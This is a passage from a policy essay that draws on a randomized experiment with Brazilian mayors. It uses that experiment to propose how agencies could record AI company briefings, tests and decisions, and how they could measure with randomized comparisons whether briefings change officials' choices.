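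*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment run with a national association of municipalities that was holding a convention for mayors in 2016. The researchers randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors in the study and invited them to a 45-minute session, where a presenter described research showing that people pay more of their taxes when the authorities send them reminder letters. About 38 per cent of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality was sending such letters. In the control group, 32 per cent were, and attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points.

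This result is credible because the invitations were random. The mayors who chose to attend were younger and more likely to have been to college, so they might have adopted the letters anyway. Comparing all the invited mayors with all those not invited avoids this problem. Only 38 per cent of the invited mayors attended, so if the session affected only those who came, being invited raised adoption by an average of about four points.

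In a second experiment, 764 officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much an early childhood programme would help children in their own municipality. Many then saw the result of a real study. On average, they moved their estimates towards the result, although about a quarter did not change theirs. They gave more weight to studies with large samples, but gave studies from the United States as much weight as those from poorer countries, which more closely resemble Brazil.

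AI officials may well behave similarly. If so, a briefing should always give the number of attempts behind a success rate, because officials will use that number. They may be less likely to discount a result because it comes from an early checkpoint or a practice network, unless somebody explains why the difference matters.

### From mayors to AI officials

The size of the effect in Brazil is a poor guide to what an AI company's briefing would achieve. The mayors heard from a non-partisan association and university researchers who gained nothing if a town sent letters, whereas an AI company gains or loses by what officials decide. A commentary on the experiment, *Do Brazilian mayors use empirical research to make policy choices?* (2021), warns that politicians may face "numerous motivated actors" who each offer selective evidence. Officials might discount such a source and respond less than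 the mayors did, or they might respond more if only the company can show them the model.

The decision was also unusually easy, because reminder letters are cheap and a mayor can introduce them without asking anyone else. Delaying the release of a frontier model is expensive and involves several agencies, and the company may challenge the delay in court.

More importantly, the researchers already had good evidence that the letters worked, so they could treat each new adoption as an improvement. Nobody has a similar list of correct decisions about AI. Officials who restrict a model after a briefing have reacted to it, but the restriction may be a mistake, as it probably was with Fable 5. A briefing may also be most valuable when it persuades officials not to restrict a model.

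Hjort and colleagues add that a recommendation without any research behind it might have worked as well. If that is also true of AI, a confident chief executive could influence officials as much with a weak result as with a strong one. The experiment still shows that a single short session can affect what a government does more than a year later, so there is good reason to measure the effect of AI briefings properly.

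### Records of briefings, tests and decisions

Press reports are not enough to show whether a briefing changed a decision. When the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the public could not tell whether officials were responding to a briefing or to their own tests. A year later, the officials themselves may not be able to tell either. Agencies would have to write down five things when they make the decision.

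| Record | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Expected decision | What the official would do without the briefing, and how likely they think the danger is | Shows whether the briefing changed anything, including a plan to act |
| Briefing | Date, people present, model version, documents, and anything the company asked for | Separates information from lobbying |
| Tests | Every relevant test by the company, including those it did not present, and the government's own results | Reveals selective or mistaken claims |
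| Decision | The action or inaction, the date, the reasons and the other sources consulted | Shows what else could explain the decision |
| Review | What later tests and events showed, six months on | Helps outsiders judge the information and the decision |

The test record would be the hardest to get, because companies would have to admit to results they chose not to show. A confidential register of planned tests would supply much of it. The agency would keep the others itself. Its inspector general, the internal watchdog that most large US agencies have, could read the classified records and publish totals, such as the number of briefings after which officials changed their plans.

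The reviewer could also use the same records to check the quality of a company's information directly. If a company told officials in March that its model succeeded in 30 per cent of attempts, and government testers later measured 60 per cent on the same version and task, the reviewer would record the gap. After a dozen briefings, officials would know whether the company's figures tend to be too low, too high or about right.

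### A comparison that would show an effect

Officials' actual decision may differ from the expected one for reasons unrelated to the briefing, because they also hear from rival companies, other agencies and the news. An agency therefore needs a comparison group, but it could not ethically withhold an urgent warning to create one. It could instead test how much a briefing adds to the evidence officials already have.

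Suppose CAISI has finished testing a model and the developer offers a briefing. Two officials with similar experience take the case and both read CAISI's results. A coin toss decides which of them also attends the briefing. Each writes a recommendation before they confer, and then they share everything, so the real decision draws on all the evidence. Later, a panel that does not know who attended judges which recommendation was better. It judges by what was knowable at the time, because judging only by what happened afterwards would sometimes reward a lucky guess.

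After 40 cases, the panel might prefer the briefed official's recommendation in 13 and the other official's in 3, and see no difference in 24. If briefings made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would occur only about 2 per cent of the time, so the agency would have fairly strong evidence that the briefings help. A split of 9 to 7 would show very little. If the officials who did not attend did clearly better, the briefings were probably misleading people. One agency might need years to collect 40 cases, but CAISI, UK AISI and the EU AI Office could use the same method and combine their results.

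A design closer to the Brazilian one would suit warnings that go to many organisations. CISA could send an urgent notice to every water utility at once, then telephone them in random order to explain the threat. After three weeks, when its staff had reached half of them, it could compare how many utilities in each half had installed the patch. With 2,000 utilities, and if about a third installed the patch without a call, the study could reliably detect a difference of about six percentage points or more. A similar trial with the 535 members of Congress could reliably detect only a difference of about 11 points or more, which is larger than the effect of attending the session in Brazil.

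Neither method works for the rarest and largest decisions, such as ordering a model off the market. For those, an investigator would have to use the records to trace who knew what and when. Companies might also exaggerate their findings if they expected credit for every decision they changed, so the panel should value a sound decision to do nothing as highly as a sound decision to act.

An agency could start by having an official write down the expected decision before each briefing. This would take a few minutes and would not require any company's agreement.
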